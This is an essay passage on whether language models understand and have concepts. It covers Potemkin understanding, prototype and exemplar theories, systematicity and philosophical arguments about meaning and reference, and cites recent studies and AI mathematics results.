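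Interpolation explains this well. In most school problems every number matters, and "but five of them" usually leads to a subtraction, so an answer based on similar problems would be 185. A system that worked out what the question meant would have no reason to subtract.

A drop in accuracy shows that a model's method is sensitive to something irrelevant, but it doesn't show that the model has no other method. People make mistakes of this kind too, especially in a hurry, and in the syllogism experiments the plausibility of a conclusion influenced both people and models. Millière and Buckner add that a wrong answer can have causes unrelated to the ability being tested, just as a right answer can come from having seen the question before.

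The models in these experiments are no longer current, and the gap between 65 and 17.5 points suggests that the weakness shrinks as models improve. But in 2026, Millière and Buckner wrote that models able to solve advanced mathematics problems could still fail on variations of "What is heavier: a kilogram of metal or a kilogram of feathers?"

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the validity of these steps can have surprisingly little to do with whether the answer is right, and that training on invalid or nonsensical steps can even improve results. A convincing written argument is therefore weak evidence that the model used it to reach its answer.

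### Potemkin understanding

Teachers usually assume that a student who can define a concept correctly can also apply it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis et al., 2025) tests whether this assumption holds for language models. The title refers to the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin is supposed to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

In their best-known example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When they asked it to fill in a missing word in a poem with that scheme, it chose a word that didn't rhyme. Asked about its choice, it correctly said the word didn't rhyme.

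Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, they asked it to classify examples of the concept, write new ones and edit existing ones. They scored the failures on a scale where 0 means no mistakes and, for classification, 1 means no better than guessing. The average score was 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for each of the other two tasks.

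Random guessing about whether something is an example of a concept is wrong half the time, so a score of 0.55 means the models were wrong in about 27.5% of cases. That is much better than chance, but a person who can state a definition would normally do better.

We would expect this result if the models drew on different training text for the two tasks. Definitions of "ABAB" are common and usually right, but applying one requires checking the sounds of particular words. The result counts against the idea that a single representation of the concept controls everything a model does with it, and fits the earlier evidence that models often combine several partial mechanisms.

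The models are from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are out of date. Mancoridis and colleagues also had models produce examples and then classify them. GPT-4o often contradicted itself, while o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, rarely did. This suggests that some of the gap closes when a model can check its work.

### New proofs and unfamiliar games

The best evidence against the charge of mere pattern matching comes from problems that nobody had solved. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI (November 2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge had found the proof with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib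 communities (November 2026) certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, after several independent checks.

The training text can't have contained this proof, so lookup can't explain it. Word-sequence counts can't explain it either, because a line of a proof may depend on a definition from thousands of lines earlier, and Lean rejects a line that merely resembles a valid one.

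A checker can catch mistakes, but it doesn't suggest what to try next, and there are far too many possible proofs for blind guessing to succeed. This counts against the sceptical view that the checker did the difficult part by rejecting a huge number of bad guesses until something worked. Alpöge also guided the approach, so the proof doesn't measure what Claude can do alone. However, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

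One proof could be an exception, but the LessWrong forum post *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

The same analysis tested the deflationary explanation that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. A program can sometimes refute a general claim by trying candidates until one contradicts it, which requires no understanding of why the claim seemed true. But among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

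Mathematicians have published a great deal about these problems, so a sceptic could still say that the proofs recombine known techniques. ARC-AGI-3 tests unfamiliar situations more directly, using small game-like environments without instructions, where the player has to work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation (March 2026) introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3*, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%.

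In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). It scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026).

These scores rule out the claim that models are helpless whenever nobody has told them the rules of a task. They are less decisive against the broader claim that models interpolate between similar cases, because developers had eight months in which they could have trained models on similar games. An environment with new rules could still be of a familiar type. The proofs could also count as interpolation if "similar cases" include any earlier use of a mathematical technique. But most human mathematics would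 then count as interpolation too, so the term would no longer be a criticism.

### Templates and rules

The remaining version of the charge is that models merely apply abstract patterns. Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a transformer on many small invented languages, so that it learned to work out the rules of a new one from a few examples. It matched people's accuracy and made some of the same mistakes. Critics found that it failed on simple variations, such as more repetitions. According to Millière and Buckner, these critics concluded that it had learned only a highly sophisticated form of pattern matching.

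The critics have a point if the model's template covers "twice" and "three times" but not "nine times", because someone who understood "times" would handle all three. But if a later model could handle any number, its template would be "repeat the action *n* times" for every *n*, which is the rule itself. A template with blanks that anything can fill gives the same answers as the corresponding rule, so no list of right answers can show which one a system is using.

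Looking inside the model helps somewhat. The network that learned to follow chains of variables used the same procedure for different letters and numbers, which Shea calls a non-content-specific computation. That is evidence of a general procedure, whether we call it a template or a rule. The charge of mere pattern matching is also easier to test if the sceptic says in advance what the template is and where it should fail. Otherwise the sceptic can attribute any success to a slightly more abstract pattern.

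None of these results settles whether a model understands what it is doing. Block argued that very different processes can produce the same answers, and this remains true after we have ruled out his machine. A Lean proof shows that each step follows from earlier ones, but it does not record how Claude found them. Whether a model understands also depends on what understanding requires. If it requires only reliable success on new problems of a given kind, the mathematical results are strong evidence for it. If it also requires treating the rule as a standard, so that a system can recognise its own departure from the rule as a mistake, then GPT-4o's correct verdict on its failed rhyme is also relevant evidence, though much harder to interpret than a score.

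## What it takes to have a concept

A concept is roughly whatever lets someone think about a kind of thing, such as whales, and recognise and reason about its members. Theories of concepts differ on what this takes. On some, having a concept means having a point or region in a space of similarities, which language models clearly have. Others require a definition, an explanation or the ability to combine concepts freely.

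### Prototypes and stored examples

In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch asked people to rate how good various things were as examples of a category. For fruit, they rated an orange higher than a squash. She concluded that people organise a category around a typical member, or prototype, rather than a list of features that all members share.

In a vector space, the obvious prototype for a category is the average of its members, and a new item belongs to the category with the nearest prototype. Suppose we score animals by how fish-like their bodies are, with dogs and cows at 0, dolphins at 5, sharks at 8, cod at 9 and tuna at 10. The average is 1.7 for the mammals and 9 for the fish. A whale at 6 is 4.3 from the mammal average and 3 from the fish average, so this method classes it as a fish.

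Robert Nosofsky's model of 1986 does without averages. It assumes that people remember individual examples and compare a new item with all of them:

P(mammal) = (sum of e^(−cd) over remembered mammals) / (sum of e^(−cd) over all remembered animals)

Here *d* is the distance from the new item to a remembered one, and *c* sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. With *c* = 1, the whale gets these figures:

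| Remembered animal | Distance from whale | e^(−d) |
|---|---|---|
| dolphin | 1 | 0.368 |
| dog | 6 | 0.002 |
| cow | 6 | 0.002 |
| shark | 2 | 0.135 |
| cod | 3 | 0.050 |
| tuna | 4 | 0.018 |

The whale's similarities to the mammals add up to 0.373 and those to the fish add up to 0.203, so the model classes the whale as a mammal with a probability of 64.7%, almost entirely because of the dolphin. If *c* is 0.1, distant examples count nearly as much as close ones, and the probability falls to 47.3%. In the full model, attention can stretch some dimensions and shrink others. Someone who learns that milk matters more than body shape can move the whale closer to the cow without remembering any new animals.

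Khandelwal's language model uses the same formula, but with squared distances, to weigh stored hidden states when choosing a word. An ordinary language model doesn't store these states, so its vectors seem more like prototypes, although they change with context.

### Gärdenfors's conceptual spaces

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed in *Conceptual Spaces* (2000) that a natural concept is a convex region, which is a region that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Assigning each point to its nearest prototype produces such regions. The points closer to one prototype than to another lie on one side of a flat boundary. Each side is convex, and so is any overlap of convex regions.

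Mammals aren't a convex category on the scale of how fish-like a body is, because a seahorse, which is a fish, might be at 4, between the dog and the whale. Adding a dimension for producing milk solves the problem, but the right dimensions can make any category convex, even a nonsensical one. The theory is therefore testable only once we have fixed the dimensions, which Gärdenfors wanted to take from perception and other independent sources.

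In a language model, flat boundaries also separate the regions where each token has the highest logit, so those regions are always convex, even before training.

### Definitions, explanations and pet fish

The oldest theory holds that having a concept means knowing the conditions that make something an instance of it. The theory explains how a whale can be a poor example of a mammal and still be fully a mammal. Typicality ratings don't refute it. In 1983 Sharon Armstrong and colleagues found that people rated 4 a better example of an even number than 106, although everyone who knows the definition knows that both are even. But few everyday words have a definition that covers all cases. Wittgenstein's example was "game". Many people who know that whales are mammals would also struggle to define "mammal".

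Another view is that concepts belong to explanatory theories. In a study published in 1989, Frank Keil told children about a raccoon that doctors had dyed and operated on until it looked and smelled like a skunk. The youngest children tended to say it was now a skunk, while older ones said it was still a raccoon. The older children seemed to assume that something other than appearance makes an animal what it is. Classing a whale as a mammal requires a similar assumption.

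Jerry Fodor objected to the view that concepts are prototypes because prototypes don't combine the way concepts do. A typical pet is something like a dog, and a typical fish is something like a trout, so averaging the two prototypes would give something halfway between them. But a goldfish is an excellent example of a pet fish, even though it is a poor example of a pet and of a fish.

One reply is that people know what pet fish are like from seeing them, so they don't need to work it out from "pet" and "fish". But people also understand "pet fish owned by dentists in Oslo", for which they have no prototype. Definitions explain this easily, since a thing is a pet fish if it is a pet and a fish.

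Fodor's objection is a serious problem for a system that only averages fixed vectors, but a transformer uses attention to give "fish" one hidden state after "pet" and another after "grilled". *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) argues that representations derived from language models combine the structure of definitions with graded membership. If so, the two families of theories need not compete.

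Fodor also treated having a concept as all or nothing. *The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) argues that this is too crude even for people, who have concepts to varying degrees. That seems right for "mammal", which a child may apply to dogs for years before applying it to whales.

### The generality constraint and systematicity

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the British philosopher Gareth Evans made recombination a condition for thinking at all. According to his generality constraint, whoever can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G can also think that *a* is G. Someone who can think that whales are mammals and that sharks are dangerous must be able to think that whales are dangerous, and also that sharks are mammals. The second thought is false, but the constraint only requires that the person can have it. (Evans made an exception for combinations that make no sense, such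 as a number being a mammal.)

The frog's fly detector does not meet this condition. It triggers a snap, but nothing suggests that the frog can combine it with other states to think that a fly is ill or that a stone is a fly. A language model can be tested by asking it to suppose that sharks are mammals and say what else would follow. This is fairer than testing whether it will say that sharks are mammals, since a refusal would be no evidence of failure.

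Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used a related idea against neural networks in 1988. Anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" also understands "Paul loves Jerry", and they called this lawful connection between abilities systematicity. The usual explanation is that the meaning of a sentence depends on its parts and how they fit together. As Millière and Buckner describe the resulting dilemma, neural networks either can't account for systematicity or account for it only by implementing the kind of symbolic system Fodor and Pylyshyn already favoured.

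The second option would undermine the case for neural networks as a rival theory of the mind. Language models could still have concepts, though, because a network that implements such a system has what Fodor and Pylyshyn thought concepts require.

Their stronger point is that systematicity should not be an accident. Depending on its training, a network could learn "Jerry loves Paul" without "Paul loves Jerry", while a symbolic system that can build one can automatically build the other. Experiments that control the training text test this directly. In one, standard transformers saw phrases such as "the dog in the garden" only as the object of a sentence, and then failed when such a phrase was the subject. Quirks of the datasets partly caused this failure, as they did the failures on more deeply nested phrases.

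Lake and Baroni's experiment used invented languages. In one, "dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" might mean doing something three times, so "dax fep" would mean three red circles. The meanings changed from one language to the next. Their transformer made some of the same mistakes as people, such as assuming that each word named one colour.

The model had trouble with extra repetitions, and critics also objected that it was sensitive to arbitrary choices, such as which label went with which meaning. Millière and Buckner think the dispute depends partly on whether the model is compared with an ideal symbolic system or with real people, who are sometimes unsystematic too. If people lack perfect systematicity, it can't be necessary for having concepts, though the trouble with repetitions has no obvious human counterpart.

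Evidence from inside networks is more favourable. Besides the mechanisms that bind names to countries and variables to values, Millière and Buckner cite a transformer in which some attention heads broadcast each word's position and others retrieve a function's arguments.

In *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*, Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026) asked small open language models, with up to 8 billion parameters, about places in the UK. A model that says Prescot is west of Todmorden should deny that it is east of Todmorden. The models were moderately accurate on multiple-choice questions but much less reliable at getting both questions in such a pair right. If a model is right 70% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets both right only 49% of the time, so low consistency suggests that the two answers don't come from a single representation of where the places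 are.

Radouane and colleagues also counted places more than 47.76 km apart as "far" from each other. Giving the models the measurements, and even this cut-off, didn't improve their answers. Someone who understood the cut-off and was given the distance would only have to compare two numbers. But these models are small, so the result is a poor guide to what the largest ones can do.

### Broad categories and good examples

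Rosch's data can also be used to compare human categories with a model's. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) combined her ratings with data from a third classic study to get 1,049 items in 34 categories. They took vectors for these items from more than 40 models and used a standard program, k-means, to sort the vectors into groups. They then scored how well the groups matched the human categories, from 0 for chance to 1 for a perfect match.

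The match averaged about 0.45 for the models' input embeddings and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. Word2vec and GloVe came close to the modern models. Sorting things into broad categories therefore takes little more than word statistics, and is weak evidence that a model has anything the richer theories of concepts require.

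The models did worse at typicality. Shani and colleagues used cosine similarity to check whether "robin" was closer to "bird" than less typical birds were. For most models, the rank correlation with human ratings was below 0.2, and even BERT reached only 0.38. Raw cosine similarity is a crude measure of how a model represents typicality, though, so these low correlations may not mean that the models lack prototype structure.

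They also argue that models compress meaning more aggressively than people do. They score a set of categories by adding two quantities:

- Complexity is the number of bits that an item's category reveals about which item it is. For eight items in two groups of four, this is log₂ 8 − log₂ 4 = 1 bit.
- Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its group.

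A lower total means a more efficient set of categories, and the models' groups always scored lower than the human ones. Shani and colleagues suggest that human categories trade efficiency for flexible reasoning. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the models' groups come from k-means, which minimises exactly this kind of distortion, and people don't form categories that way. The models' scores also did not correlate significantly with their results on a general knowledge test.

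### Odd one out

Another way to compare concepts is to show three objects and ask which is the odd one out. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) had models make 4.7 million such choices about 1,854 objects. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), the models were ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also processes images.

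The analysis gives each object a list of non-negative numbers and adjusts the lists until their dot products predict which two objects go together. With the toy vectors from the start, "whale" (4, 3), "shark" (4, 0) and "cow" (0, 5), the dot products are 16 for whale and shark, 15 for whale and cow, and 0 for shark and cow. Softmax then gives a 73% chance that the cow is the odd one out and a 27% chance that the shark is.

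Du and colleagues needed 66 dimensions, many of them easy to interpret, such as whether something relates to animals. The dimensions also correlated with activity in human brain regions that respond to particular categories, such as faces and places. Xinhua (2025) reported that models trained on images as well as text made choices more like people's.

This is good evidence that models and people treat the same things as similar. It is less informative about classification, because either answer about the whale is reasonable. Someone who pairs it with the shark may still know that it is a mammal.

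### Smell, movement and feeling

Models may learn some aspects of a concept from text better than others. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, had four models rate about 4,442 words using the same instructions people had received. The models rated, for instance, how exciting a flower is, how much one experiences it by smelling, and how much with the torso.

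For each model and scale, they checked whether the model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. The table counts the cases where they found no evidence that the model agreed less.

| Type of scale | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Not about the senses or movement | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Senses | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

None of the models except GPT-4 had any success on the senses or movement. GPT-4 and Gemini, which had trained on images, did better on scales related to vision. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, take this as evidence that vision adds something to language, but they also ask how much sensory experience language already contains. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a later study in which training a model on some of the human ratings substantially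 improved its other ratings. Part of the gap may therefore come from how the models used what they had learned from text.

A gap of this kind doesn't show that a model lacks the concept. Xu and colleagues note that people born with little or no sight respond to colour concepts much as sighted people do, and few people would conclude that blind people have no concept of red.

Newer models show a different gap, in what they associate with abstract words. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, asked 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to list whatever came to mind for 293 abstract words such as "justice". They sorted the answers into four types: senses and movement, emotions and inner states, social life, and verbal associations. Models gave more verbal associations than people did, and fewer answers about emotions and inner states.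 Across the words, the best model's mix of types correlated at 0.37 with the human mix, while two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. In a second experiment with different words, the corresponding figures were 0.33 and 0.91.

When the researchers instead asked the models to rate 751 nouns on 14 named dimensions, such as emotion or morality, the best correlation was 0.76, compared with 0.89 for people. Larger models did better on the ratings but not on the free lists. The models evidently contain much of the information but don't produce it unprompted.

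How much this matters depends on the theory of concepts. If the concept of justice consists of the experiences it calls to mind, models have a different one from ours. If it consists of knowing what counts as just, the free lists are almost irrelevant.

The models in these experiments were also much more like one another than like people. Hu and colleagues found something similar inside 23 open models, where the way context moved some words in one model helped predict how it would move other words in another.

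### Tests for animals, infants and patients

Psychologists have long had to decide whether subjects who can't explain themselves have concepts. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), the abstract of a talk, suggests applying the same tools to AI. It doesn't list criteria, but three well-known kinds of test give an idea of what they could be:

- **New examples.** In 1964 Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to peck at photographs that contained people, and the pigeons went on to sort photographs they had never seen.
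- **Noticing a change of category.** Infants look less and less at a series of cats. If they then look longer at a dog than at another cat, they can tell the two categories apart.
- **Agreement between tasks.** Some patients with brain damage fail on the same animal whether they have to name it, draw it or match it to a sound. This suggests that they have lost the concept, and not just the word.

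Language models clearly pass the first two in some form, but the third is harder for them. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared several ways of measuring the same concepts. A model's lists of features accounted for 89% of the variation in people's similarity ratings, while its odd-one-out choices accounted for only 69%. That result is old, but the later models that could define a rhyme scheme and yet couldn't use it had the same kind of problem.

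The abstract also says that models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence. If so, this affects how we interpret every test borrowed from psychology. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* points out that a few questions are enough to test a person because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. A model that misunderstands in other ways could pass the same short test and still lack the ability the test was meant to detect.

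### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz think that the internal evidence already justifies talk of concepts. They distinguish three tiers of understanding:

1. Conceptual understanding means having a feature that unifies the different ways a thing can appear, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does for descriptions, languages and pictures.
2. State-of-the-world understanding means connecting features into facts, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist, or keeping track of a changing Othello board.
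3. Principled understanding means finding a rule behind many facts, as the small network did for addition modulo 113.

For the first tier, they stress that the bridge feature's strongest responses are only to the bridge, and that strengthening the feature changes what the model writes. They add that the network links features to one another, such as "cat" to "mammal" and "furriness". According to a long philosophical tradition, grasping a concept consists in making such links. For example, nobody grasps "bachelor" without connecting it to "unmarried".

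The most serious objection is that unifying appearances is too weak a test for having a concept. A spam filter responds to widely varied messages, ignores most others, and determines what happens to each one. But it can't entertain the thought that spam is profitable, so by Evans's standard it has no concept of spam. The links between features don't fully answer this objection. Furriness isn't part of what it is to be a cat, since some cats are hairless, and the network stores the link between furriness and cats in the same kind of weights as the fact that the bridge is in San Francisco. Beckmann and Queloz set aside the old dispute about whether conceptual and factual connections can be sharply separated, although the line between their first two tiers depends on the answer.

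The objection works against the first tier as a general definition, but it doesn't apply to every feature. When researchers replaced Claude's features for Texas with those for California, the model named California's capital, so the features for the two states could at least fill the same role in a longer computation. This is a limited form of the recombination that Evans required, and the spam filter has nothing like it. It seems fair to call features "conceptual" only if they pass such tests.

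### What a grasp of "mammal" would add

A system could place whales near dolphins and seals, and even near the word "mammal", purely because the words appear in similar contexts. *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure* (2026) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. It built networks of free associations, definitions and category relations from humans and from language models. The human networks were distinct, in that merging any two lost information. The networks from Mistral and Llama 3 partly overlapped, possibly because some of the category relations the models produced were really associations.

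Inference separates the two better than similarity does. In 1994 Evan Heit and Joshua Rubinstein found that people were more willing to extend a fact about anatomy to whales if it was true of bears than if it was true of tuna, but the reverse was true for facts about behaviour. A single measure of distance between the animals can't explain both results. People seem to use "mammal" only where it explains something.

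The same approach gives several tests for a language model, using invented facts so that it can't have read the answers:

| Question | Overall similarity suggests | A grasp of "mammal" suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Sharks have an unusual liver enzyme. Do whales? | probably | not on this evidence |
| All mammals have the enzyme. Do whales? | perhaps, as they resemble other sea animals that lack it | yes |
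| All whales have the enzyme. Do all mammals? | as likely as the reverse | not necessarily |
| A newly found animal looks like a trout but is warm-blooded and feeds its young on milk. What is it? | a fish | a mammal, though a very odd one |

A current chatbot would probably answer all four correctly. It could do so using separate rules of thumb, so the next step would be to intervene on the model, as researchers did with Texas and California. Suppose they replaced "mammal" with "fish" in the hidden state for "whale". If the model uses a single concept, its answers about milk, lungs and warm blood should change together, while its answers about size and habitat stay the same. If only the answer to "Is a whale a mammal?" changes, the model has learned the label separately from the traits the label is supposed to explain.

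## Whether relations among words can give them meaning

Even if a model passed all of those tests, some philosophers would deny that the word "whale" means anything when the model uses it. Pretraining uses only text, so the model learns how words relate to other words. The question is whether such relations, or anything else about a language model, can connect the word to the animal.

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, distinguishes inferential semantics, which covers relations between words, such as "whale" implying "animal", from referential semantics, which covers relations between words and things, such as "whale" and whales. Søgaard suspects that even the sceptics would agree, if pressed, that models have inferential semantics, so most of the dispute is about reference.

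### The Chinese room and the dictionary

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined sitting in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, which he can't read. He finds the shapes in the rulebook, copies out the shapes it prescribes and passes them back. His answers convince the people outside that he speaks Chinese, but he understands none of it. He argued that a computer following the same rules wouldn't understand Chinese either.

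Searle later set out the argument in three premises:

1. Programs work on symbols by their form alone (syntax).
2. Minds have contents, which are about things (semantics).
3. Syntax alone is not enough for semantics.

It follows that running a program is not enough to have a mind. Few people dispute that minds have contents, so critics mostly attack the claim that syntax is not enough for meaning. The best-known reply is that Searle is only one part of a system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do everything in his head and still not understand. But his answer relies on his own sense of what he understands, which may be a poor guide to a process he is merely carrying out.

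In 1990 Paul and Patricia Churchland compared Searle to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. The magnet does produce waves, but their frequency is far too low for anyone to see them. Searle's room makes his premise vivid but doesn't prove it, and Søgaard treats the premise as an empirical claim that could turn out false.

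In 1990, Stevan Harnad compared the difficulty to trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. The learner goes from one unknown word to the next and never finds out what any of them means. The argument assumes that links to other meaningless symbols can't give a symbol meaning, and that a system without senses has only such links.

Harnad's own solution is to connect only some basic words directly to the world. A system that can recognise horses and stripes by sight can then learn "zebra" from a description. A second reply is that words can get their connection to the world from the people who use them, even if the system has no senses.

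### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this worry to language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it becomes good at predicting replies. Then it cuts the cable and impersonates one of the islanders.

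The octopus handles small talk well. When the other islander describes a home-made coconut catapult, praise is an adequate reply. But when she writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus can't give her any useful advice.

| Step in the argument | Main reply |
|---|---|
| Meaning is a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, usually about something outside language. | Meaning could instead consist in a word's role among other words. |
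| Text contains only the expressions. | The expressions have a history of use that connects them to things. |
| A system trained only on text therefore can't learn meaning. | Training data can reveal what it never states. Othello-GPT learned to track a board from lists of moves. |

The bear example is a weak part of the argument. The octopus had read only two people's messages, while language models train on many accounts of bears, sticks and emergencies. Current chatbots can give sensible advice about such emergencies. Bender and Koller could reply that the advice is meaningful only to the reader. But if they don't count good advice as evidence of understanding, they can't use the octopus's failure to give any as evidence that it didn't understand.

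### The argument from speakers' intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models can't have these intentions. Their argument doesn't depend on whether the models have contact with the world.

To support the claim about words, they imagine that Sita sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat and assumes that she means that, but most people would still judge that what she said was false. So her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though the most natural interpretation was different.

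They extend this to words in general. Marks on paper have no meaning of their own, and conventions differ between communities. "Boot" means footwear in Canada but can also mean a car's luggage space in Britain, so a speaker's intention has to determine which convention applies.

These intentions need not be conscious. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, a speaker has implicit beliefs about meaning if she has internal units that correspond to words and reflect what the words stand for. She has an implicit intention if the thought made of those units explains what she says. They give several reasons why a language model has nothing of the kind:

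| Reason | Reply |
|---|---|
| "Bat" gets the same vector whether it means the animal or the sports equipment. | This is true of the embedding, but attention gives "bat" different hidden states in different sentences. |
| Tokens are often not units of meaning. | Neither are letters, and later layers can combine the pieces. |
| The same design can process proteins or brain scans, so nothing marks its vectors as language. | What a network represents may depend on its training as well as its design. |
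| Training rewards only the prediction of tokens. | This is the redescription fallacy. |
| The model has no memories of a place to consult when someone asks for directions. | Claude 3.5 Haiku used an internal state for Texas to get from Dallas to Austin. |

The blogger anotherpanacea, in *Denotation Without Answerability*, adds the comparison with brain cells, which have no intentions either, though people do.

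Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case against implicit intentions is therefore weak, partly because researchers can look inside a model for what their definition describes. But finding an internal state that corresponds to Texas and affects the answer isn't enough to show that the model intends to talk about Texas.

### Reference through a chain of use

A sailor in 1700 who thought whales were fish still referred to whales when using the word. Semantic externalism, which Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s, attributes this to how the sailor learned the word, not to what the sailor believed about whales. The sailor learned it from people who had learned it from others, in a chain that goes back to the animals.

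Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this to text. In a version of their example, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats it to her teacher. Gödel proved it, so her claim is false, but it is still about Peano, even though she knows nothing else about him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's training text likewise consists of words with a history of use. If the model belongs to the community that uses "Peano" to refer to Peano, then the model's word "Peano" refers to him too.

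The difficulty is that Kripke also required an intention. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor, because the speaker has to intend to use the name as others did. There are several answers:

- Mandelkern and Linzen say that any such intention must be slight, roughly an intention to take part in the language, and that nobody has clearly shown whether models have it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that so general an intention can't decide between two meanings of "bat".
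- Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, argues that a model's design can do the work of the intention. As Millière and Buckner explain, Kripke's requirement was there to keep later use continuous with earlier use, and developers build models to reproduce the patterns of earlier use.
- Jessica Pepp drops the requirement. People sometimes refer to things involuntarily, and children use names competently at an early age. Pepp concludes that mechanical repetition can be enough.

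*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects Koch's view that human chains of communication extend to the names a model produces, but allows that the model's outputs can have meaning and be true or false.

Names that many people share make the chain harder to trace. Cappelen and Dever proposed that a name refers to the main source of the information a system associates with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that the main source for "Muhammad" might be a famous boxer, in which case a chatbot telling a customer named Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. A better version of the view would trace the chain through the prompt. If the customer's name came from a bank's records, those records connect it to him, whatever the training text contains.

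Pepp's answer seems to me the most consistent, though it implies that a system could refer to whales while grasping nothing about them. Emma Borg accepts this consequence. She argues that a model's words have their public meaning, but that the model lacks the "original intentionality" that real understanding requires.

### Borrowed meaning and new names

A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* means what the original means, though the copier intends nothing. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend a similar view of language models, which they call bibliotechnism. They argue that even sentences nobody has written before inherit their meaning from human text, because the model takes its words from that text and combines them in ways that depend on whether people could understand the result.

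Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a photocopy keeps its meaning only because the copier preserves the author's text. They think a model's output has only the "ersatz" meaning that readers give it when they pretend a competent speaker wrote it. They compare the output to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to look like an English sentence.

The comparison leaves out an important difference, since only the ant's connection to English is accidental. If English speakers had always spelled "whale" as "whole", a model trained on their text would spell it that way too, while the ant would leave the same trail. Grindrod also thinks that the model's outputs are meaningful, because meaning something in a language depends on a linguistic system that already exists.

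The reference of newly coined names is harder to explain as inherited from the training text. Suppose a model draws a castle out of keyboard characters, calls one of its towers "Brindlespire", and then uses the name consistently. Nobody in the training text used that name for that tower, so the model has no reference to inherit.

Lederman and Mahowald respond with interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and intentions if crediting it with them best explains its behaviour. On this view, the model's naming the tower is evidence that it intends to refer, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny. Pepp suggests a more basic ability to have a particular thing in mind, without full beliefs and intentions. A sceptic could say that "Brindlespire" begins to refer only when the user adopts it, but that is harder to defend if the model uses the name correctly for several pages before the user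 replies.

### Meaning as conceptual role

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) question whether meaning needs reference. "Perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machine exists, and "justice" is meaningful although nobody can point to it. They draw on Ned Block's work from 1986 and hold that a concept's meaning comes from its role among other concepts. Text is good evidence of these roles because people use the concepts to produce it.

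Logical words are the easiest case. Someone means "and" by a word if they infer "A and B" from A together with B, and infer each of A and B from "A and B". A model could learn to make these inferences from text alone.

One problem is holism. If every link contributes to a word's meaning, then a model that learns one new fact about whales no longer means the same thing by "whale", and no two people mean the same thing by it either. Proponents can say that meanings only need to be similar, or that only some links matter, but they have no agreed way to tell which links those are.

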